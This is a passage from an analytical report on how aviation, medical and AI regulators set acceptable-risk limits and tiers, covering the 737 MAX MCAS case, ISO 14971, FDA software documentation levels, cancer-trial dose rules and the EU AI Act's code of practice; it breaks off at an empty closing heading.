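Suppose an aircraft would crash if two sensors failed in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰), which meets the limit. But if 1% of sensor failures have a shared cause, such as a mechanic who calibrates both sensors wrongly, both fail together about once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷), which is 100 times the rate the limit allows.

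Regulators therefore added a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. Designers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight and make sure the aircraft survives. If a manufacturer cannot show that several failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one. The FAA exempts failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would rule them out, but it does not let manufacturers justify an exemption with probabilities.

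From the beginning, the principle that no single failure should cause a catastrophic failure condition mattered more than the numerical limit. Because of this principle, the Concorde standard gave no probability for an individual catastrophic failure condition.

The FAA has other reasons for not relying on probability alone. Failure rates for components are usually imprecise, and the FAA does not think anyone can yet usefully quantify pilots' errors. Design mistakes in complex systems are also hard to find by testing, because engineers cannot test every possible state. For these mistakes the FAA accepts "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors that becomes more rigorous as the possible harm becomes more severe. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, the FAA does not accept the design just because the failure's calculated probability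 is one in a billion.

Multiplying probabilities has another weakness when failures can go unnoticed. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance that a backup valve has failed unnoticed, and the main valve fails once in 100 million hours. The combined probability is one in a billion per hour, which meets the limit. But in a tenth of the fleet, a failure of the main valve alone would cause a disaster.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the regulation that accompanies the new guidance, addresses cases where two failures would be catastrophic together and one could stay hidden for more than one flight. EASA already addressed these cases. The chance of the hidden failure must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and once it has happened, the chance of the catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour. Manufacturers must also eliminate dangerous hidden failures as far as practical, which is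 the closest this rule comes to ALARP.

### The matrix for day-to-day risks

Certification covers an aircraft's design, but airlines and airports must also manage risks such as tired crews, flocks of birds and building work beside a runway. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, offers them a risk matrix in its *Safety Management Manual* (2018).

The matrix has five levels of likelihood, from "extremely improbable" to "frequent", and five of severity, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Of its 25 cells, six are intolerable, twelve tolerable and seven acceptable. An organisation must act immediately on an intolerable risk or stop the activity. It can continue with a tolerable risk if it has suitable safeguards, though sometimes a manager must first agree to accept the risk. An acceptable risk needs no further reduction.

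For example, an airport might judge that a truck could stray in front of a landing aircraft during building work, and rate the severity as "catastrophic" and the likelihood as "remote". This combination is intolerable. If escorting every truck reduces the likelihood to "improbable", the risk becomes tolerable and a manager can allow the work.

ICAO rates a catastrophic outcome as only tolerable even when it is extremely improbable, so no safeguard would make this risk "acceptable". The certification rule allows a catastrophic failure condition if it is extremely improbable and meets the rules on single and hidden failures.

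The two designs suit different decisions. A certifier makes one decision about an aircraft that may fly for decades, and manufacturers and foreign regulators need to be able to check it. An airport's safety manager has many changing risks and must decide which to deal with first. ICAO defines likelihood mostly in words, such as whether an event has happened rarely or often, so two managers can easily rate the same risk differently. This inconsistency matters less for setting priorities than for certifying an aircraft.

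### The Boeing 737 MAX

The certification rule depends on the manufacturer choosing the right category, and Boeing chose the wrong one for the 737 MAX. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted higher and farther forward, which made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow (FAA, 2022). To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

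MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from either could trigger the software. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Boeing rated mistaken activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes the assumptions behind this rating. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the stabilizer moving and counter it immediately, without exceptional skill. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the standard procedure of switching off the electric trim. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance.

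Boeing had pilots try out the failure in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabilizer, not the faulty sensor that might cause it. The pilots therefore did not experience the other effects of a bad sensor, including a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. One sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar fault, killing 157.

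A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before with the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Boeing's assumption was therefore not absurd, but two of the three flights on which crews faced the fault ended in crashes. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

A failure's severity category affected how closely it had to be analyzed. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's investigators, states in a passage quoted by AirInsight that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to trace how each part could fail or to work backwards from the failure to its possible causes. Only "hazardous" and "catastrophic" ratings required these analyses.

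According to AirlineRatings, the investigators also found that, because of the lower rating, Boeing did not test repeated activations or the full 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement that MCAS could command at low speed. According to the NTSB, however, Boeing said its simulator tests did include the maximum movement MCAS could command. Boeing also said that pilots reassessed the hazard after it extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016 and left the category unchanged.

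Boeing's rating of the MCAS failure allowed it to happen up to 10,000 times as often as a "catastrophic" one and exempted it from the single-failure rule. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance then in force, required a fail-safe design. If Boeing had rated the failure "catastrophic", a system that one faulty sensor could set off would almost certainly have failed the single-failure test. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* gives some evidence for that rating, describing a ten-second MCAS test scenario that a Boeing test pilot labelled "catastrophic".

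The wrong category was one of several causes. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), KNKT listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that Boeing had expected crews to handle malfunctions within three seconds, although the crews did not know the system existed.

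FAA oversight failed too. The FAA had asked a panel of experts from NASA and the aviation authorities of ten countries and regions to review the certification. The panel found that Boeing's documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function, according to *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019). Too few FAA specialists worked on the MAX, and they knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). The panel also found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees authorised to approve design changes for the FAA.

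The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) warns in its summary that complying with every regulation does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe, because its systems may interact in ways the regulations do not cover. It also criticises the rule for modified aircraft. Because the MAX was a modified 737, Boeing had to reassess only the parts that the changes affected, and the process did not adequately address how the effects of many changes might add up.

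### What changed after the crashes

US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Under the FAA-approved redesign, MCAS compares both sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the stabilizer so far that the pilots can no longer control the plane with the column alone. Boeing also had to analyse MCAS together with the systems connected to it. The FAA made every compliance decision on the redesign, delegating none to Boeing's employees.

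The wider reforms concern the assumptions behind the category. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA and called for better ways to test assumptions about how pilots respond. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of how systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond, and the FAA did so in its 2024 guidance. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to limit the harm should now check that they will notice the problem and can act in time, and consider what happens if they respond late or do nothing.

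The FAA based the 2024 regulation on work that an advisory group finished in 2010, and the NTSB recommendations it addresses date from 1999 to 2014, so it is not mainly a response to the MAX. The regulation added "hazardous" as a formal category in the American rule and set the limits on hidden failures, but it left the probabilities unchanged. Keeping them was reasonable, because a stricter limit on catastrophic failures would not have applied to a failure that Boeing had rated as major.

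### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Aviation can use numerical limits partly because its failures are bounded. Engineers can list an aircraft's functions and how each might fail, and even the worst category usually means the loss of one aircraft. The FAA also leaves sabotage out of the external events that manufacturers must consider. AI developers cannot do the same, because misuse is one of their main concerns. In the voice assistant example, all the added losses come from criminals, who will look for new methods when a safeguard stops the old ones. A probability calculated from past failures does little to predict what an opponent who adapts will do. Some AI harms, such as the spread of biological weapons, also have no obvious upper bound.

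Aviation also has long records. Before they set a limit, regulators knew roughly how often aircraft crashed, and manufacturers can draw on years of data about similar parts. By 2019 there was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, averaged over five years, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. AI developers can build comparable records for frequent harms, such as mistakes in transcribing medical notes, and numerical limits may work for those harms. They have no such record for catastrophes, and they replace their models so often that data about one may not apply to the next.

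The FAA has ways to handle missing data that may suit AI better than the one-in-a-billion limit. When a manufacturer cannot validate the critical data for a new kind of system, the FAA expects extra caution in the analysis or the design. The manufacturer may be able to relax that caution once the system has a record in service. For emergency exits and lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of the probability test, because evacuations vary too much to determine the probabilities.

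AI developers could also adopt the single-failure rule, requiring that no single broken safeguard be enough to allow a catastrophe. They wouldn't need to estimate how often safeguards break, but they would have to show that the safeguards are independent, which may be difficult. If a second copy of a model checks the first copy's answers, and the same trick gets a harmful request past both, the two count as one safeguard.

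Finally, an aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a design, and American and European regulators use the same probabilities. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. A regulator with the power to refuse approval would partly solve this problem, but the FAA had that power over the MAX and had too few specialists who understood MCAS when it approved the plane.

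## How is acceptable risk judged in medicine?

Medical regulators set no single limit on risk for all treatments, because the patient who bears the risk of a treatment usually also receives its benefit, and the size of that benefit varies widely. A drug that killed one user in 100 would be unacceptable for headaches but might be a good choice for a cancer that kills most patients within a year. Aviation regulators, by contrast, allow the same probability of a catastrophic failure in every large passenger aircraft.

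Judgments about whether a drug's risk is acceptable can change greatly, as they did for thalidomide. Doctors prescribed it around 1960 as a sedative and for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. The drug was as dangerous to a fetus as before, but the benefit was larger and the controls made fetal exposure much less likely.

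Weighing risk against benefit is easiest to defend when both fall on the same person. That is largely true of an AI system that warns nurses about sepsis, but not of the voice assistant in the fraud example, whose customers get the benefit while strangers lose the money.

### How device manufacturers judge risk

Manufacturers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management. The current edition, ISO (2019), requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable level because, according to ISO, acceptability depends on the device's context and intended use.

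Suppose a company makes an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. Before assessing the pump, the company sets the criterion that any one hazard may kill a patient in at most one of every million uses. It then lists the hazards, including a fault that makes the pump run too fast. To estimate the risk from this fault, the company multiplies the probability that the fault exposes a patient to an overdose by the probability that the overdose kills. If these are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50, the risk is 1 in 500,000, which is twice the limit.

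The company must now reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design, otherwise by adding protections such as alarms, and only as a last resort by putting warnings in the manual. If a mechanical flow limiter stops nine out of ten overdoses, the risk falls to 1 in 5 million and meets the criterion.

If nothing practicable brings the risk below the limit, the pump may still be acceptable, but the company must assess whether the medical benefits outweigh the remaining risk, according to *ISO 14971:2019*, a guide from the software vendor Mitigon. The Seoul pledge, by contrast, makes no exception for a model with large benefits. The medical approach is more sensible for a life-saving device, but it gives manufacturers an incentive to exaggerate benefits. An expert quoted by Criterion Edge, a medical-writing firm, warned that the analysis needs objective evidence as well as theoretical risks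 and benefits.

The company also has to judge all the remaining risks together. Johner Institute, a German consultancy, notes that the 2019 edition allows separate criteria for individual risks and for the total. The individual criteria determine whether a hazard needs more safeguards, and the overall criteria determine whether the company can market the device. A device can fail the overall criteria because its many small risks add up to a large one, a problem the aviation rule can miss.

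Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer weighs a device's risks and benefits for a whole group of patients. The standard doesn't cover the decision to use the device in a particular clinical procedure, so the doctor and patient have to weigh the risks and benefits again for one person. A drug pump that is acceptable in general may be a poor choice for someone who could take the drug as a tablet.

Allowing manufacturers to choose their own criteria is unusual. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compared four safety-critical industries and found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk. In this respect, ISO 14971 looks more like the Seoul pledge than like nuclear or aviation regulation. But device manufacturers have less freedom than AI companies. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, senior management must base its policy on regulations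 and relevant international standards. For most devices that could seriously hurt someone, an outside reviewer also examines the manufacturer's reasoning and can keep the product off the market.

### "As far as possible"

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to keep reducing risks "as far as possible", meaning as far as they can "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, a company need not add another alarm to its pump if the addition would lead nurses to ignore all the alarms. *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, from the British standards body BSI, likewise notes that a manufacturer may not need a safeguard that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

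Under ALARP, a manufacturer can omit a safeguard whose cost is grossly disproportionate, but the EU duty requires a device manufacturer to show that the safeguard would leave patients worse off. The objection to ALARP in the European annexes to the 2012 edition of ISO 14971 was that it lets manufacturers consider cost. The EU duty also applies to small risks, whereas HSE demands less when a risk is broadly acceptable.

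Taken literally, the EU rule would require a company to spend any sum to prevent a one-in-a-billion injury. In practice, reviewers judge a device against the state of the art, which Johner Institute describes as generally accepted good practice rather than the limit of scientific knowledge. Cost therefore probably still affects the judgment implicitly, since a safeguard that no manufacturer can afford will not become accepted practice. ALARP makes this trade-off more explicit, but it also makes it easier for companies to excuse not reducing a risk further.

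### Device classes set the amount of scrutiny

Regulators also sort devices into classes by risk, and the United States has three. Most devices in Class I, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. Manufacturers of Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, usually have to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III includes most devices that sustain life or pose the greatest potential risk, such as pacemakers, and their manufacturers usually need approval based on clinical evidence. The EU has four main classes and also requires more outside review for the higher ones.

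These classes are tiers of scrutiny. The manufacturer of a higher-class device must provide more evidence before the regulator decides. No class means "unacceptable". Regulators have approved many pacemakers, although a faulty one can kill, and they can ban or recall a Class I device. Unlike an aviation severity category, a device class does not set a maximum probability of failure.

### The FDA goes from three levels to two

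In 2023 the FDA reduced the number of tiers it uses for medical software. Since 2005 it had asked manufacturers to rate their software's "level of concern" as major, moderate or minor. Roughly, a software failure could cause death or serious injury at the major level and minor injury at the moderate level, and was unlikely to hurt anyone at the minor level. The level determined how much documentation the FDA wanted.

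The new guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2023 FDA Guidance* (2023), has two levels of documentation, "Basic" and "Enhanced". A manufacturer should provide Enhanced documentation if a software failure could create a situation with a "probable risk of death or serious injury" to anyone. The FDA uses "probable" only to exclude purely hypothetical risks, so the threshold is low. The manufacturer must also consider foreseeable misuse and weak cybersecurity.

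In its webinar *Final Guidance* (2023), the FDA explained that a forehead thermometer needs Basic documentation and a hospital ventilator needs Enhanced documentation. Both are Class II devices, so the documentation levels distinguish between products in the same device class. Other Enhanced examples include a sepsis alarm and an AI system that looks for disease in retinal images.

Manufacturers at both the Basic and Enhanced levels submit a risk assessment, the software's requirements, a diagram of its structure and a list of known bugs. Under *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions, Final Guidance* (Fulmer, Paulsen and Deoras, 2023), Enhanced submissions also include a detailed design specification and tests of the software's separate units and of how they work together. Basic submissions need full test reports only for the system as a whole.

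The manufacturer chooses the level based on the risk before safeguards, so it cannot promise a good safeguard and then submit less evidence about it. The FDA also warns that the probability of a software failure is often hard to estimate, and that unrealistically low estimates can lead to the wrong safeguards. When the probability is hard to estimate, it advises manufacturers to set it to 1, so the choice of level depends almost entirely on severity. For the infusion pump, this would mean assuming that the overdose happens and asking how badly it could hurt the patient.

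Fulmer and colleagues, all FDA officials, listed the aims of the update as timely access to safe devices, less burden on manufacturers, clarity and simplicity, and consistency with a 2016 law and recognised standards. These aims are mainly administrative, and the FDA did not argue that three levels had led it to misjudge devices. The change is therefore weak evidence that two tiers are safer than three. It better supports the view that an extra tier should serve a practical purpose, because if reviewers would ask for much the same documents in two tiers, the boundary between them only creates arguments.

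Removing a middle tier also requires reassigning its devices to the remaining tiers. The FDA's 2021 draft guidance had four triggers for Enhanced documentation, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues a Draft Guidance for Content of Premarket Submissions*. Simons, in *Premarket Submissions of Device Software Functions*, expected that draft to increase the burden most for former moderate-level devices. After manufacturers asked for more flexibility, the FDA simplified the test and raised the number of worked examples from 5 to 27. Under the final wording, software that could cause only minor injury should generally need only Basic documentation.

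### A similar cut in IEC 62304

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, may also go from three tiers to two. The current edition has safety classes A, B and C. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk, given the safeguards outside it. Class B software could contribute to a minor injury, and class C software to a serious injury or death. In the draft second edition, Level I would roughly replace class A and Level II would replace classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025).

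Kaestner and Furlong report in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304* that, under the draft, software qualifies for Level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible. Kaestner, who has helped write the standard since 2013, cautions that the wording may change.

Both reforms use two tiers but divide them at different levels of risk. Software that could cause a minor but not negligible injury would generally fall into the FDA's lower tier, but into the higher tier of the IEC 62304 draft unless it was very unlikely to contribute to harm. 8fold Governance describes the draft's new levels as aligned with the FDA's approach, but notes that they would effectively apply class C requirements to all class B software. Kaestner's statement that the standard is not aligned with any particular regulator's guidance fits the draft better.

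It is also unclear whether two levels would be simpler than three. In Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Kaestner said that the change "comes with some challenges". An earlier attempt at a second edition stalled because the main parties could not agree. Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that members of a German committee were discussing whether manufacturers could bring back something like classes B and C inside Level II. If they did, the standard would still have three tiers in practice.

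The cut has not happened yet. The 2025 draft drew almost 1,500 comments, and Johner Institute does not expect a final draft before 2028 or publication before about 2029. The revision was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), so manufacturers must continue to use classes A, B and C.

### Five grades for side effects

Before 1983, clinicians running cancer trials used their own terms and grades to describe harm to individual patients, which made results difficult to compare, according to the US National Cancer Institute (NCI). In 1983, NCI introduced a common scale, which researchers, drug companies and regulators around the world now use.

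*Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025) is the current version of NCI's scale for grading adverse events. An adverse event is any unfavourable sign, symptom or disease that occurs around the time of a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. The scale has five general grades, but NCI defines them separately for each kind of event.

| Grade | General meaning | Anaemia (haemoglobin in grams per decilitre) | Cardiac arrest |
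|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, with no treatment needed | From 10 up to the lower limit of normal | Not used |
| 2 | Moderate, or limits activities such as shopping | From 8 to just under 10 | Not used |
| 3 | Severe, or limits self-care such as washing | Below 8, or the patient needs a transfusion | Not used |
| 4 | Life-threatening | Life-threatening | Life-threatening |
| 5 | Death | Death | Death |

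Not every event has every grade. Cardiac arrest has no mild grade, and lymphopenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells, has only grade 1. The separate definitions let two hospitals give the same blood test the same grade, which a general word like "severe" would not.

The definitions are less useful for comparing different kinds of events. A patient with grade 3 anaemia may need one transfusion and feel better the next day, while a patient with grade 3 pain may be unable to dress. Both events count as "severe", but patients might not consider them equally bad. This is a problem for anyone who wants one scale for many AI harms. The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) notes that the medical scale is widely used but has not been validated.

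### Turning grades into a yes-or-no rule

The grades measure severity but not likelihood, so they cannot by themselves determine whether a dose is too high. Before an early trial begins, researchers therefore specify which side effects are bad enough to count against raising the dose. These are called dose-limiting toxicities. They might include any event of grade 3 or higher that the drug probably caused in the first 28 days, except brief nausea and blood counts that recover quickly. Each patient is then classified as having had a dose-limiting toxicity or not.

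In the traditional "3+3" design, researchers give three patients a low dose and count how many are affected:

- If none of the three is affected, the next three patients get a higher dose.
- If one is affected, three more patients get the same dose. The researchers raise the dose only if none of these three is affected.
- If two or more are affected at any point, the researchers stop raising the dose.

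The maximum tolerated dose is usually the highest one at which no more than one of six patients had dose-limiting side effects. Researchers therefore tolerate an observed rate of 1 in 6 (17%) and reject 2 in 6 (33%).

With so few patients, the rule makes many mistakes. If each patient has a probability p of a dose-limiting toxicity, the chance that the researchers raise the dose is:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

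The first term is the chance that none of three patients is affected. The second is the chance that exactly one of the three is affected and none of the next three is.

| True chance of a dose-limiting toxicity | Chance that researchers raise the dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

Researchers following the rule would have about a one-in-six chance of going beyond a dose that seriously harms half of all patients. They might also stop too soon. If three successive doses each have only a 10% risk of serious harm, the chance of stopping at one of them is about 26% (1 − 0.906³, where 0.906 is the chance of continuing past each dose). The rule specifies exactly what to do for each count of patients harmed, but that count is a poor estimate of the risk.

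Converting five grades to yes or no also discards information. A death and a grade 3 rash can each count as one dose-limiting toxicity. Constant grade 2 diarrhoea in six patients may not count at all, although few people could bear it for the months or years they might take a modern cancer drug. Partly for this reason, the FDA's Project Optimus has urged companies since 2021 to compare several doses of a cancer drug instead of defaulting to the highest tolerable one.

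The result also depends on where NCI sets the boundaries between grades. A platelet count of 20,000 per cubic millimetre was grade 4 under version 5 of the scale but is grade 3 under version 6, where grade 4 starts below 10,000. In a trial that counts only grade 4 platelet loss, a patient with that count could stop a dose increase under version 5 but not under version 6.

Despite these faults, a fixed rule is useful in early trials because researchers don't yet know whether the drug works, so they can't weigh its risks against its benefits. Much of any benefit will also go to later patients. The rule at least prevents researchers from deciding, after a bad result, that another dose increase would be worth it.

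### A numerical limit for impurities

Medicine has some fixed numerical limits, including one for impurities in drugs. Manufacturing can leave traces of chemicals that damage DNA and may cause cancer. Guideline M7 of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, generally limits the extra lifetime cancer risk from such an impurity to 1 in 100,000. For an impurity with no cancer data of its own, the usual limit is 1.5 micrograms a day for life, though some highly potent groups of chemicals need stricter limits.

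If good animal data exist, a company can calculate a specific limit. In M7's own example, a daily dose of 21.3 milligrams of ethylene oxide per kilogram of body weight gives tumours to half of rats. The guideline assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, as in the linear no-threshold model for radiation. A risk of 1 in 100,000 is 50,000 times smaller than one in two, so the limit for a 50-kilogram person is:

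21.3 mg ÷ 50,000 × 50 = 0.0213 mg, or 21.3 micrograms a day

M7 allows higher daily doses of an impurity for shorter treatments. Someone who takes a drug for ten years instead of 70 could take in seven times as much of the impurity each day, or 10.5 micrograms, and reach the same total. The guideline allows 10. For treatments of up to a month, the same calculation would allow about 1,280 micrograms a day, but M7 allows only 120 to leave a safety margin.

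A lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, spread over 70 years, is about 1 in 7 million per year, well below HSE's broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million. The gap is wider still for deaths, which are what HSE's figure covers, because not everyone who gets cancer dies of it. Nobody could detect so small an increase among patients, more than a third of whom will develop cancer anyway, so the 1 in 100,000 figure is a convention for setting limits rather than a prediction.

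A single limit works here because an impurity usually has no benefit to weigh against its risk. Regulators did take the drug's benefits into account when they chose the limit, and allowed ten times the 1-in-a-million risk often used for contaminants in food. M7 also permits higher limits when a disease is severe and patients have few alternatives. It does not apply to drugs for advanced cancer, some of which damage DNA themselves.

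## Do AI laws use one limit or several tiers?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 works much like medical device regulation, in which a device's class determines how much evidence the regulator requires and a separate judgement determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable. California and New York instead define catastrophe in law and let companies decide how to avoid it. None of these laws sets a maximum probability of harm, although aviation and nuclear regulators do.

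### How the EU sorts uses of AI

The AI Act puts AI systems into categories according to what people use them for.

| Category | Examples | What the law requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, or reading employees' emotions at work without a medical or safety reason | Nobody may sell or use AI for these purposes. | February 2025 (two new bans from December 2026) |
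| High-risk systems | Ranking job applicants, scoring credit, or controlling a safety function in a lift | The provider must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and assess the system before sale. | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots and deepfakes | Companies must tell people that they are dealing with AI, or label the content. | August 2026 |
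| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost nothing specific to AI. | |

The categories can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is a high-risk system and also has transparency duties.

The voice assistant in the fraud example would normally be subject only to transparency duties, even if the yearly chance of $100 million in added fraud losses rose from 4% to 40%, because the category depends on the use and not on a risk estimate. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it makes fewer mistakes than the recruiters it replaces. The Act exempts a listed use that poses no significant risk, such as software that only converts CVs to a common format, but the provider makes and documents that judgement itself.

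Lawmakers considered likelihood and severity when they drew up the list, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a use only if its risk is at least as great as that of uses already there. A company can therefore work out its duties from a description of its product, without estimating risk. But the same duties apply to carefully and carelessly built systems that do the same job.

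Even the top category depends partly on how severe the harm is. The ban on manipulative AI, for instance, covers only manipulation that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026.

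Selling a system designed to produce such material is illegal whatever safeguards it has. A general image generator is illegal only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it without significant technical changes, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Its provider can therefore make it legal by adding good filters. Under the strict definition that Schuett and colleagues use, the first rule is a red line and the second is not. The second works more like a limit on residual risk, since the regulation's preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently" reduce its likelihood, a term it doesn't define.

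The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category. AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component of a product, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, a change that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists first among those that companies should prioritise. The EU said it did this partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. The AI Act still sorts systems by risk, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS noted in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*.

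### A second test for high-risk systems

Companies may sell systems that the Act classes as "high-risk", so the label does not mean that the risk is intolerable. Article 9 adds a test for these systems, with much the same steps as ISO 14971. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before it turns to other safeguards, and it must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand.

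The Act uses tiers to decide who must take the test and a single limit to decide who passes, but it doesn't set the level of that limit. The phrase "technically feasible" is also demanding. It seems closer to "physically possible" than to the "reasonably practicable" of British law, and it makes no explicit allowance for cost. How strict it is in practice will depend heavily on the standards.

For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system, and no outside reviewer checks it before sale. Infusion pump makers, by contrast, usually need an outside reviewer's approval.

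### Commitment 4 of the EU's code of practice

Categories of use don't fit a general-purpose model, which can write both CVs and computer code. The Act therefore classifies these models separately. All their providers have some duties, mainly on transparency and copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

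Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance for these models assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Their statement appears alongside the guidance in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

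Under the chapter, a provider first lists the systemic risks from its model. The list must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider works out scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", a cell in a risk matrix, or a pair of ranges, with probability in percent and severity in euros.

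Under Commitment 4, the provider uses these findings to make a decision. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" in terms of what the model can do. Other measures, including estimates of risk, are optional, so most of these tiers will be capability thresholds despite their name.

Suppose a provider tests its model on 40 tasks that involve breaking into simulated company networks, and sets tier 1 at 5 completed tasks, tier 2 at 12 and tier 3 at 20. Under its published plan, a tier 2 model needs monitoring for misuse, and a tier 3 model is unacceptable until expert attackers have failed to get past its safeguards.

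The new model completes 17 tasks, which puts it in tier 2. But the provider must also apply a safety margin, which has to allow for three things:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may have failed to bring out everything it can do.
- People may get around the safeguards.

If users of earlier models typically found tools that let them complete four more tasks, a sensible margin is at least four. Since 17 + 4 = 21, the provider should treat the model as tier 3.

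The model is unacceptable until the tougher safeguards are in place. The provider must hold it back, restrict it or, if it is already on sale, withdraw it as necessary. It must then add safeguards and repeat the identification, analysis and decision. The same applies if the provider can foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable. Like a device manufacturer, the provider must also judge whether all the risks together are acceptable.

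At least one tier must lie above the model's present level, so this provider will need a tier 4 before any version completes 20 tasks. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. A single-line scheme has no equivalent of these requirements, which make the provider plan for a danger it doesn't yet face.

The code has no general equivalent of the ALARP duty for risks below the acceptable limit. A provider that has shown its risks to be acceptable, with a safety margin, must keep them acceptable and continue monitoring them, but it need not reduce them further, even if it could do so cheaply.

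The rules are looser for risks outside the four. A provider must consider threats to fundamental rights, privacy and democratic processes, but if it identifies a systemic risk for which tiers are unsuitable, it can use another criterion. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), some of the politicians who negotiated the AI Act complained that an earlier draft of the code made assessing risks to rights and democracy voluntary.

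The chapter also applies a marginal-risk test, easing some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the model's provider does not have to publish a summary of the risk assessment. The reference can be any model that was on the market before the chapter came out, if the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. A newer model can also become a reference once it has completed the full process, so the baseline can move. This could allow the gradual build-up of risk that Ziosi and colleagues describe, which a fixed reference would prevent.

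### Should providers choose their own limits?

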